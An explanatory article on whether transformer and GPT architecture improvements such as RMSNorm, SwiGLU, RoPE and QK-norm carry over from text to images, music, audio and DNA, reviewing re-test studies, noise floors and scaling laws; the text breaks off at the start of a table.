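# Whether improvements to the transformer and GPT architecture carry over from text to music, images and other data

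## What does it mean for an architecture gain to carry over?

The transformer is a neural network design that makes predictions by passing a sequence of tokens, which are units such as pieces of words, through a stack of similar blocks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and OpenAI later based its GPT family of language models on it. Transformers now also handle images, video, written music, recorded sound and DNA, because all of these can be represented as sequences of tokens.

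Since 2017, researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer and tested most of them on text. A change that lowers a language model's error may not do the same for a model that predicts pixels or musical notes. A change *carries over* if, in the new domain, it improves on a baseline that has been tuned fairly, by more than the noise between training runs. Applying this definition requires some knowledge of what happens inside a transformer block.

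### Inside a transformer block

Before the first block, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learns during training. In the original design, each vector has 512 numbers. Every block receives one vector per position and returns another of the same length, so blocks stack easily. Vaswani and colleagues used six blocks in each half of their translation model.

Attention is the part of the block that moves information between positions. From each vector the block computes three others, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with learned matrices. It then compares the query at one position with the key at every position by taking dot products. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at that position is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,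 the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The square root keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. At $d_k=64$ that is a standard deviation of 8, and scores that large would push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. Dividing by 8 brings the spread back to 1. The original model runs eight such attention computations, or heads, side by side in each layer.

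The feed-forward layer comes next. It works on each position separately, so nothing passes between positions here:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$$

In the original model this widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and projects back to 512.

Both parts have a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, so each part only has to learn a correction to its input. A normalization step keeps the size of the vectors steady from block to block. Vaswani and colleagues placed this step after the addition. Researchers later moved it to the input of each part, an arrangement called pre-norm, because deep models train more reliably that way.

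Attention alone doesn't account for the order of tokens. Shuffling the input tokens would shuffle the outputs in the same way and leave them otherwise unchanged. The model therefore needs a position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector, determined by the token's position in the sequence. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results.

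In generative models, the block also includes a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. The fourth token of a sequence can then draw only on tokens one to four.

A GPT-style model is a stack of masked blocks trained to predict the next token. The translation model also had an unmasked stack to read the source sentence, which GPT-style models omit. Because of the mask, one pass over a sequence trains the model on a prediction at every position. To generate, the model samples a token, appends it and runs again. Many transformers outside text are not GPT-style. An image classifier, for example, usually attends in all directions and outputs a single label. When a change borrowed from language models fails in such a classifier, the cause may be the images or the different training task.

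### Four changes now standard in language models

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a community-standard language model with parts including RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE, and lists Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral as families that use it. QK-norm has become a common addition.

RMSNorm simplifies the normalization step. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and multiplies by a learned gain $g_i$. RMSNorm drops the mean:

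$$\bar a_i=\frac{a_i}{\text{RMS}(\mathbf a)}\,g_i,\qquad \text{RMS}(\mathbf a)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i^2}$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesized that LayerNorm succeeds because of rescaling and that recentring is dispensable. They tested RMSNorm, which omits recentring, on translation, question answering, image classification and matching images with captions. Quality was comparable to LayerNorm, and running time fell by 7% to 64% depending on the model. In one translation network, 1,000 training steps took 501 seconds instead of 665, and the translation score was 22.4 instead of 22.6. The gain they reported was in speed, so a test that measures only accuracy could miss it. The size of the saving also depends on how efficiently the software runs LayerNorm.

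SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layer. It computes two projections of the input and uses one as a gate on the other, multiplying them component by component:

$$\text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x)=\big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2,\qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This takes three matrices instead of the plain layer's two. To keep the number of weights the same, Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. With vectors of 768 numbers, both versions have about 4.7 million weights per layer. SwiGLU lowered the loss on held-out text from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Without knowing why SwiGLU helps on text, nobody can work out in advance which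 other kinds of data it should help with.

RoPE, or rotary position embedding, replaces the sines and cosines at the input. It rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) sets out the two-dimensional case, where a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ are complex numbers and $\theta$ is a fixed angle:

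$$\text{score}(m,n)=\text{Re}\left[(q\,e^{im\theta})(k\,e^{in\theta})^*\right]=\text{Re}\left[q\,k^*e^{i(m-n)\theta}\right]$$

The star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the rotation of the key, so the score depends on the two positions only through their difference $m-n$. If $q=k=1$, the score is $\cos((m-n)\theta)$, which is the same for positions 7 and 5 as for positions 107 and 105. For longer vectors, RoPE splits the components into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out that the rotation adds position without changing a vector's length.

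QK-norm normalizes the queries and keys before attention compares them. *IMU-1* (2026) describes the problem it addresses: during training the queries and keys can grow without limit, and the resulting scores saturate the softmax. Henry and colleagues proposed the idea for translation in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), where they scaled each query and key to a fixed length. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the form now common, which applies RMSNorm within each head:

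$$\hat q=\frac{q}{\text{RMS}(q)}\odot\gamma_q,\qquad \hat k=\frac{k}{\text{RMS}(k)}\odot\gamma_k$$

Here $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ are learned gains. With the gains at 1, both vectors have length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so their dot product cannot exceed $d_k$ and the score after division cannot exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$. At $d_k=64$ the maximum score is 8, however large the raw queries become. Some recent open language models normalize across all heads at once, according to *SwiftQK* (2026). "QK-norm" therefore refers to several computations, and anyone claiming that it helps needs to specify which one.

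### How other data become tokens

The most literal way to feed an image to a GPT-style model is to list its colour values. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and each value becomes one token from a vocabulary of 256. A 32×32 image therefore gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 tokens. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) trained models on images in this form, row by row, at sizes of 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32.

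A 32×32 color image flattened into one token per color value becomes a sequence of 3,072 tokens. Attention compares every position with every other, so each head computes about 9.4 million scores before the mask removes about half. Henighan and colleagues reduced this computation with sparse attention, which skips most of the pairs. Flattening also distorts distance. If the three values of each pixel are kept together, the pixel to the left is 3 tokens back and the pixel directly above is 96 tokens back, although both touch the current pixel.

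A vision transformer typically shortens the sequence by cutting an image of 224×224 pixels into patches of 16×16, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each patch holds 768 colour values, which a learned matrix projects directly to a vector. Patches suit recognition better than GPT-style generation, because they don't come from a finite vocabulary and the model therefore cannot predict the next one by choosing from a list.

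Images can also be represented with learned codes drawn from a fixed list, called a codebook. A separate network compresses the image to a small grid and replaces each cell with the number of the nearest codebook entry. Henighan and colleagues turned 64×64 images into either a 16×16 grid with 4,096 possible codes or a 32×32 grid with 1,024. The 16×16 version needs 256 tokens, compared with 12,288 for raw values. It also keeps far less information, at most 3,072 bits compared with 98,304, and the transformer never receives the detail that the compressor discards. For video, they encoded 16 frames at 256 codes each, or 4,096 tokens in all.

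Written music has natural tokens in its note events. A common scheme uses tokens to start or stop one of 128 pitches, move time forward and set loudness. A three-note chord that lasts one second might take eight tokens: one to set loudness, three to start the notes, one to move time forward and three to stop the notes. These tokens are instructions for playing and don't encode the sound of the instrument.

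Recorded sound is much denser. At 24,000 samples a second, ten seconds of raw audio is 240,000 numbers. An audio codec, which is also a learned compressor, replaces each short slice with a few codes. The first code gives a rough version of the slice, and the others refine it. At 75 slices a second and eight codes per slice, ten seconds becomes 6,000 tokens. DNA is the simplest case, since each of its four letters can serve as a token.

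### Measuring a gain

A GPT-style model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, and researchers report the average over data held out from training. The loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token.

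Raw losses from different domains can't be compared directly. Guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 1.39 nats per DNA letter, 5.55 per colour value and 10.8 per token with GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary. A loss of 2 would therefore be good on ordinary text but worse than guessing on DNA. Sequence length also matters, because even a reduction of 0.01 nats per token adds up to about 31 nats over a 3,072-token image.

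A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the training compute. Henighan and colleagues used

$$L(x)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is one of those three quantities and $L_\infty$, $x_0$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, the part no model could remove because the data are partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as $x$ grows. The reading of $L_\infty$ as true unpredictability rests on an assumption, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the data exactly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a version that handles model size $N$ and dataset size $D$ together, $L=E+A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}$, with $E$ as the irreducible loss.

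Compute provides a common unit for comparing architecture gains across different kinds of data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined the compute-equivalent gain for improvements made after training, and the same method works for architecture. One trains the baseline and the variant with the same compute $C$, then estimates the compute $C'$ that the baseline would need to match the variant's performance. The gain is $C'/C$, so a value of 2 means that the baseline would need twice as much compute.

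In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) generalized this from a single number to a function of compute, since a change might help more at one scale than another. On a small text model with 3.6 million parameters, they measured gains of 1.17 for SwiGLU over GELU, an older activation function, 1.09 for RMSNorm over LayerNorm in the same position, and 1.44 for RoPE over the original sine and cosine position encodings. They expect the RoPE figure to depend on sequence length, and they used sequences of only 128 tokens.

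These figures depend on the baseline they were measured against. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four modern components at once (activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), multiplying the separate gains predicted a total factor of 3.55. The measured total was 1.33 from their fitted curves, or 2.7 from individual training runs. Both are lower than predicted because the components' gains overlap. A change that improves a bare transformer in a new domain may therefore add much less to one that already has the other components.

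The same percentage cut in reducible loss also corresponds to different compute gains in different domains. If a variant multiplies the reducible loss by a factor $r$ at equal compute, the gain is $r^{-1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent relating reducible loss to compute. A 1% cut is equivalent to about 11% more compute when $\alpha$ is 0.1, but about 5% when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Henighan and colleagues found that exponents differ between domains, and even between resolutions of the same images.

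Any of these measures can mislead when the difference is small, because training the same model with different random seeds gives slightly different results. The spread of those results is called the noise floor. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times and obtained average benchmark scores of 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, a standard deviation of 0.0021. They treat any claimed gain below about 0.005 as indistinguishable from chance. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the same procedure gave standard deviations of 0.0015 and 0.0013 for two other designs. The noise floor also depends on the data, so someone who tests SwiGLU on piano music has to measure the spread on piano music.

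In Shazeer's results, SwiGLU led the plain layer by 0.053 nats after a short training run, clearly more than the 0.005 to 0.010 by which repeated runs varied. GELU led by 0.014 at the same point, nearly three times the baseline's spread, but was 0.002 behind by the end of full training. Repeating short runs guards against a lucky seed but cannot show whether an early lead will last.

A fair comparison also requires tuning the baseline for each type of data. A learning rate that works well for text may work poorly for audio codes, and a variant that is only less sensitive to the learning rate will then look like an improvement.

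### Three separate claims

With these terms in place, three claims come apart that people often run together:

1. The plain architecture works in a new domain.
2. Its loss there follows the same form of scaling law as on text.
3. A particular change that helped on text also helps there.

A researcher can show that an architecture works, or that its loss follows a scaling law, by training a single design, but showing that a change helps requires training designs with and without it and comparing them. Henighan and colleagues provide strong evidence of the first kind. They trained transformers on images, video, mathematics problems and mixtures of text and images, and the loss followed the same form of scaling law in each case. Those results don't show whether a change such as SwiGLU improves an image model.

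If the baseline's loss follows $L_\infty+(C_0/C)^\alpha$ and the variant's follows the same formula with $C_1$ in place of $C_0$, the compute-equivalent gain is $C_0/C_1$. Fitting a scaling law to the baseline, however precisely, gives $C_0$ but not $C_1$, which could be smaller than $C_0$, equal to it or larger. The variant could also have a different exponent, in which case the gain would grow or shrink with scale.

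Henighan and colleagues also found a design choice that did not carry over. The best ratio of a model's width to its number of layers was about 10 for images, video and mathematics, but about 100 for language. This is only one choice, and it concerns only a model's proportions, but it shows that different kinds of data can share the same form of scaling law and still work best with different architectures.

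Some changes seem more likely than others to depend on the type of data. RoPE encodes distance along a line, which suits a sentence but fits poorly with a flattened image whose vertical neighbours sit 96 tokens apart, so image researchers have developed two-dimensional versions. RMSNorm and SwiGLU act on each position separately, regardless of order, so they may depend less on the type of data. QK-norm keeps attention scores from growing too large, so it should help little where scores stay moderate. These are reasonable guesses to test, but even on text, changes with a plausible rationale have often failed to produce a gain. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) re-tested a large collection of published changes on language tasks and found that most made no meaningful difference.

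The adoption of a part in successful models is some evidence that it does no great harm in the setting where people use it, but poor evidence that it brings a gain. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that adopted SwiGLU, and their engineers presumably do not keep parts that hurt. Narang and colleagues similarly take the rarity of adoption as a sign that most changes do not transfer. But teams choose parts for other reasons too. RMSNorm takes less compute, and QK-norm can prevent a training failure without improving a run that would have succeeded anyway. Teams also inherit whole recipes along with the software that runs them fast, and may never train a version with one part removed.

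In Shazeer's experiment, GEGLU, a similar activation to SwiGLU, finished with a slightly lower loss (1.633 against 1.636). The difference is too small to be meaningful, and SwiGLU's later popularity is not evidence that it was better.

Adoption across domains has the same weakness, because it shows that people used a method without showing how much it helped. QK-norm, for example, went from translation to ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters, and then into recent language models. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data. That is a fair description of practice, but the paper's experiments measure how much faster a mathematically equivalent implementation runs. They don't test whether an image model with RoPE beats the same model with another position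 encoding.

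## Do architecture gains hold up within text?

If an architecture change's gain does not replicate on text, where researchers developed it, the change is a poor candidate for images or music. Two groups, one in 2021 and one in 2026, re-tested large sets of published changes on text, and both found that most of the gains disappeared.

### The 2021 re-test

Narang and colleagues programmed more than 40 changes into a single codebase, the one behind Google's text model T5, and trained every variant in the same way. T5 has the two stacks of the original translation model. The baseline had 223 million parameters and already included pre-norm. Each model learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, over about 34 billion tokens. The researchers then trained it further on language understanding (a set of tasks called SuperGLUE), summarization and question answering. Separately, they trained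 each variant from scratch to translate English into German. Some of the results:

| Model | Final loss (lower is better) | SuperGLUE | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 1.863 | 73.67 | 26.58 |
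| Transparent attention (extra links between layers) | 1.874 | 54.31 | 26.80 |
| Dynamic convolution (a filter over nearby tokens) | 2.047 | 58.30 | 17.03 |

Many of the changes that helped were small, such as new activation functions and RMSNorm. Others required extra parameters or slowed training. The Switch Transformer, for example, has 1.1 billion parameters, although it does about as much arithmetic per token as the baseline. Several of the helpful changes also originated in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test, which suggests that implementation details matter more than they should.

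Even the re-test's evidence for SwiGLU is not fully independent, since Shazeer proposed SwiGLU, led the work on the underlying software and co-authored the re-test. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.17-fold compute gain from SwiGLU in separate code. Their evidence is more independent, but it comes from a far smaller model.

Transparent attention failed to carry over even between text tasks. With the same code and model size, it slightly improved translation but lowered the SuperGLUE score by 17 points.

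The losses are firmer evidence than the SuperGLUE scores that SwiGLU and RMSNorm help. Swapping the baseline's activation function for GELU left the final loss unchanged at 1.838 but raised the SuperGLUE score by four points. The Evolved Transformer also scored higher than the baseline on SuperGLUE, despite a higher loss. The baseline's SuperGLUE score may have been low by chance. Narang and colleagues ran each model five times, but only for the first eighth of pre-training, so the repeats don't measure noise in later tasks such as SuperGLUE.

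To explain why so few changes worked, Narang and colleagues concluded that many plausibly do not transfer between implementations and applications. They doubted that their code was the cause, because one of the transformer's inventors had written it and it had already produced leading results. They also thought their tasks covered most uses of transformers on text. To check for programming errors, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementation was correct.

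Poor tuning is harder to rule out as a reason some changes failed. Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, arguing that a useful improvement should not need special settings. They tuned one failed design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two of 25 attempts improved on the first result. The best one cut the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, against 2.182 for the baseline at the same point in training, which closed about 60% of the gap. It reduced the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and enlarged the model slightly, so much of the improvement came from removing most of the repetition that made the design distinctive. Still, an improvement of that size would be enough for a change that had narrowly failed to beat the baseline.

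### The 2026 re-test

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with larger models and mostly newer modifications. They tested 19 modifications, three of which were combinations (their count of 20 includes the baseline). Each model was a GPT-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens of English in sequences of 1,024 tokens. They used the same training recipe throughout and scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 tasks, including commonsense questions and reading comprehension. They then trained some of the variants again at 3 billion parameters.

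The table gives each change's difference from the baseline of the same size, in percentage points. The baseline's standard deviation at 1.2 billion parameters is 0.21 points.

| Change | What it alters | At 1.2B | At 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Attention weights | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Placement of normalization | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-norm | Queries and keys | +0.53 | +1.39 |
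| Sandwich Norm | Normalization before and after each part | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Feed-forward layer | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Attention scores | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-norm with GEGLU | Two parts at once | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| GEGLU | Feed-forward layer | +0.05 | Not run |
| LayerScale | Size of each part's correction | −0.91 | Not run |
| SSMax | Attention scores | −6.21 | Training failed |
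| Sigmoid attention | Attention weights | −16.12 | −18.03 |

Six of the 19 changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six did worse by more than two, and the other seven were indistinguishable from it. GEGLU was among those seven, which agrees with Shazeer's original result that GEGLU and SwiGLU perform almost identically.

Testing 19 changes can also produce false successes. If none of them had an effect and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one passing would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed the corrected test.

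Softpick, in the form that Zhao and colleagues used, computes the ordinary softmax weights over $n$ tokens, subtracts $1/n$ from each and sets negative results to zero, so tokens that would have received less than an equal share of attention receive none. For example, if four tokens have weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the first ends up with 0.45 and the others with zero.

HybridNorm normalizes the input of the attention part but moves the feed-forward part's normalization back to its original position after the residual addition, which makes deep models harder to train. It worked as a drop-in change in the smaller model, but at 3 billion parameters training broke down on all three random seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. The larger model has 28 blocks instead of 24, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra depth. Tuning the training settings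 for HybridNorm might have prevented it.

### How firm are the 2026 results?

The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Zhao and colleagues treat the baseline's standard deviation as exactly known, although it is a rough estimate from three runs, and they trained HybridNorm only once at 1.2 billion parameters. They report a 0.027 probability of a difference this large arising by chance, after correcting for the other tests. A t-test that allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation gives about 0.11 before any such correction.

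Softpick has better support. They ran it three times, and every run beat the best of the three baseline runs. Their t-test gives a probability of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by 19, so it too misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. They repeated Softpick because its first run had done well, but the repeat runs scored about as high, so its gain of nearly one point at this size is probably real.

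The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the repeat runs changed the order of the training data. If they did not, the measured noise is too small. Retraining the baseline on different hardware shifted its validation loss by 0.015, more than the 0.012 improvement from QK-norm.

At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline. But Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so the seven results are weaker evidence than seven independent successes would be. The same seven changes gained an average of 0.5 points at the smaller size and 1.2 at the larger. If the larger baseline happened to score 0.7 points too low, that would account for the whole increase. Such an unlucky run would be about three standard deviations off if the noise were the same at both sizes, but nobody measured the noise at 3 billion. The baseline would have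 to be 0.9 points too low to erase even the smallest of the seven gains. The larger models also saw fewer than 8 tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for the smaller ones, so size was not the only difference.

Because the training recipe was fixed, the failures show only that a change does not help when added to an existing setup. It might still help if the training were tuned for it. LayerScale, for instance, came from image transformers, whose developers tuned their training around it. It starts by multiplying each part's correction by 0.0001, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model using it may not have caught up within 23 billion tokens. Sandwich Norm, which came from a model that generates images from text, did show a small gain. All the training data were in English, so the results don't show whether any of these changes behaves differently in other languages.

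The implementation may have caused some of the failures. SSMax multiplies the attention scores by $s\log n$, where $s$ is a learned number. With the paper's starting value of $s$ and $n=1{,}024$, the multiplier is about 8.3. Zhao and colleagues present this as a close match to standard attention, which multiplies the scores by $1/8$, because $1/8.3$ is about 0.12. But that match would hold only if SSMax divided the scores by 8.3, and it multiplies them. If the code follows the description, SSMax starts training with scores at least eight times as large as the baseline's, which is enough to saturate the softmax.

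Sigmoid attention, which converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1 and then divides by the sequence length $n$, raises a similar doubt. Its validation loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy across 12 tasks fell by 16 points to 32%, about the score expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to attention becoming too diffuse to pick out a single token. They cite LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. However, they report losses of only 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks, so the figures for individual tasks account for at most 11 points of the 16-point drop in the average.

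The formula suggests another possible explanation. In training and validation, $n$ was always 1,024, but many test questions are much shorter. If $n$ follows the length of the input, the tokens in a 128-token question would get attention weights eight times as large as the same tokens received in training. The model could then have a normal validation loss and still fail the tests. Measuring its loss on short sequences would help show whether this happened.

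The paper is also unreliable about which components production models use. It attributes the combination of QK-norm and GEGLU to Llama-3 and Gemma-2, but elsewhere describes both models as using SwiGLU. The combination's success at 3 billion parameters is therefore not evidence about either model.

### The best architecture depends on size

Zhao and colleagues compared two sizes. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues covered a wider range in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), training ten architectures with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They used the same software as Narang and colleagues, and several people worked on both studies, so this work extends the earlier study more than it independently checks it. The table shows the loss on held-out text for some of the designs. The plain transformer has 16 million parameters at the smallest size and 2.9 billion at the largest.

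| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Gated feed-forward layer | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | Not run |

The Evolved Transformer matches the plain design at the tiny size but ends 0.06 behind it, so tests at the tiny size alone would not have shown that it would fall behind. Performer, which approximates attention to make it more efficient on long sequences, starts behind the plain design and improves only half as much between the base and large sizes.

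The gated layer, GEGLU, matters most here because it is a close relative of SwiGLU. Its lead shrinks from 0.12 to nothing as the models grow. Part of the lead at the tiny size comes from extra parameters, since the gated model has 26 million and the plain one 16 million. Task results are also erratic. On SuperGLUE, the gated model trails by 4.0 points at the large size and leads by 1.4 at the largest. One result for each model and size is too few to distinguish a fading gain from an unlucky run, but the figures do not support the assumption that a gain measured on a small model will persist in a large one.

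Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each architecture's improvement with compute and concluded that the plain transformer scales best. The slope alone is a poor guide, because a design can have a steep slope just by performing badly at low compute. The mixture of softmaxes, which combines several output distributions into one, had a lower loss than the plain transformer at every size, yet its fitted slope was 0.43 against the transformer's 0.54. The more useful pattern is that designs that left attention alone mostly scaled much like the plain transformer, while those that replaced or approximated attention mostly scaled worse.

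Even without the sigmoid attention result, these experiments show that models with the same loss can differ in usefulness. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the input stack with a fixed learned mixing of positions, had the same loss as the large plain transformer, 1.61. After further training on GLUE, another set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 57.3, while the transformer scored 86.4. This gap is 29 points, although Zhao and colleagues describe their own 16-point gap as several times larger than any that Tay and colleagues found. A new attention mechanism for music or images could therefore match the baseline's loss and still produce a worse model.

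### How much did architecture contribute to progress on text?

Language models have improved greatly overall, which needs explaining if most changes fail. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models and fitted a scaling law in which better methods make a given amount of compute more effective each year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their estimate implies that better methods had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute.

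To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the predicted loss for transformers and leaves it unchanged for other designs. The fitted reduction was 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, even this small reduction corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2. For the same reason, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate also comes from comparing published models, which differed in many ways besides architecture. For example, Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of text each model could use, and transformers may benefit more from long passages than the recurrent networks they replaced.

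Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, by training both at a range of sizes. Reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

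When they extended the curves to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated a 3,360-fold gain from all the improvements they considered. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of it: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better division of compute between model size and training data. Only the first is a change of architecture. SwiGLU, RoPE and RMSNorm are part of the remaining 12%.

Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves across several orders of magnitude. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measured loss at the low end, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The exponent was almost the same for a transformer with modern parts (0.093) as for one with older parts (0.089), so they concluded that the newer parts help about equally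 at every scale. But over a millionfold increase in compute, that small difference would multiply the gain by about 1.8.

At the small budget of $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all these methods together give perhaps a 20-fold gain. Because the gain depends on scale, a researcher training a small model on a limited collection of piano pieces should expect a gain closer to 20-fold than to 3,360-fold, even if every method carries over perfectly from text.

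Much of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might, and an experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), points the same way. Patel and Han combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models using up to $10^{19}$ operations. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer recipes gave a compute gain of 3.7 and newer data a gain of 12. The recipes also include better optimizers and training schedules, so architecture accounts for only part of the 3.7.

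They tuned little beyond the learning rate, and their models were too small to benefit from parts such as QK-norm that keep large training runs stable. They argue that better recipes helped mainly by making larger runs possible, which a comparison at equal compute does not capture.

Their experiment also gives some hope for transfer. When they combined every recipe with every text collection, a simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better recipe helped by roughly the same amount whichever collection they used. However, they trained each combination only once, and all the collections were mainly text, although one included computer code and patents. The larger gain came from data, specifically from finding and filtering better web pages. It is less useful in other domains because a filter for web pages cannot select better recordings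 or piano scores.

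## Do the scaling laws of text hold for images, video and other data?

Language models improved largely because researchers trained bigger models on more text and used scaling laws to plan each step. The same strategy works on other data only if a plain transformer can learn from that data and its loss falls predictably as the model grows. Experiments since 2020 suggest that both conditions hold for images and video. The best balance between model size and amount of data is less settled, and it varies with the data, the training task and how carefully the model is tuned.

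### A language model trained on pixels

In 2020 OpenAI trained Image GPT, which used the GPT-2 architecture to predict the next pixel in an image treated as a sequence of pixels. The researchers deliberately left out anything designed for images, such as two-dimensional position encodings or convolutions, which are filters that look at small neighbourhoods of pixels. To save compute, they reduced the colours to a palette of 512, so each pixel took one token instead of three and a 32×32 image took 1,024 tokens.

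OpenAI's Image GPT models had between 76 million and 6.8 billion parameters. To test what each model had learned, OpenAI froze it and trained a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal vectors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 96.3% accuracy. SimCLR, a leading convolutional network that also learns without labels, reached 95.3%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the largest Image GPT reached 72.0% and SimCLR 76.5%. Models that predicted pixels better also classified images better, although OpenAI had not trained them to recognize objects.

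Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 graphics processor, while MoCo, a convolutional method with similar accuracy, took about 70. The language architecture could learn images with almost no changes, but it needed roughly 36 times as much compute as a network designed for images. OpenAI presented the work as a proof of concept.

### One formula for several kinds of data

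Later that year, Henighan and colleagues measured how loss falls with scale. They trained GPT-style models on about 100 million web images, about 100 hours of video, computer-generated mathematics problems, and pairs of images and captions. For text, they used earlier results, including GPT-3's. In each domain they fitted the formula introduced earlier, $L_\infty+(x_0/x)^{\alpha}$, once with $x$ as training compute and once with $x$ as model size. They also estimated how the best model size grows with the compute budget. The table gives the irreducible loss from the compute fit, in nats per token, and the three exponents.

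| Data | Irreducible loss | Loss against compute | Loss against model size | Best model size against compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
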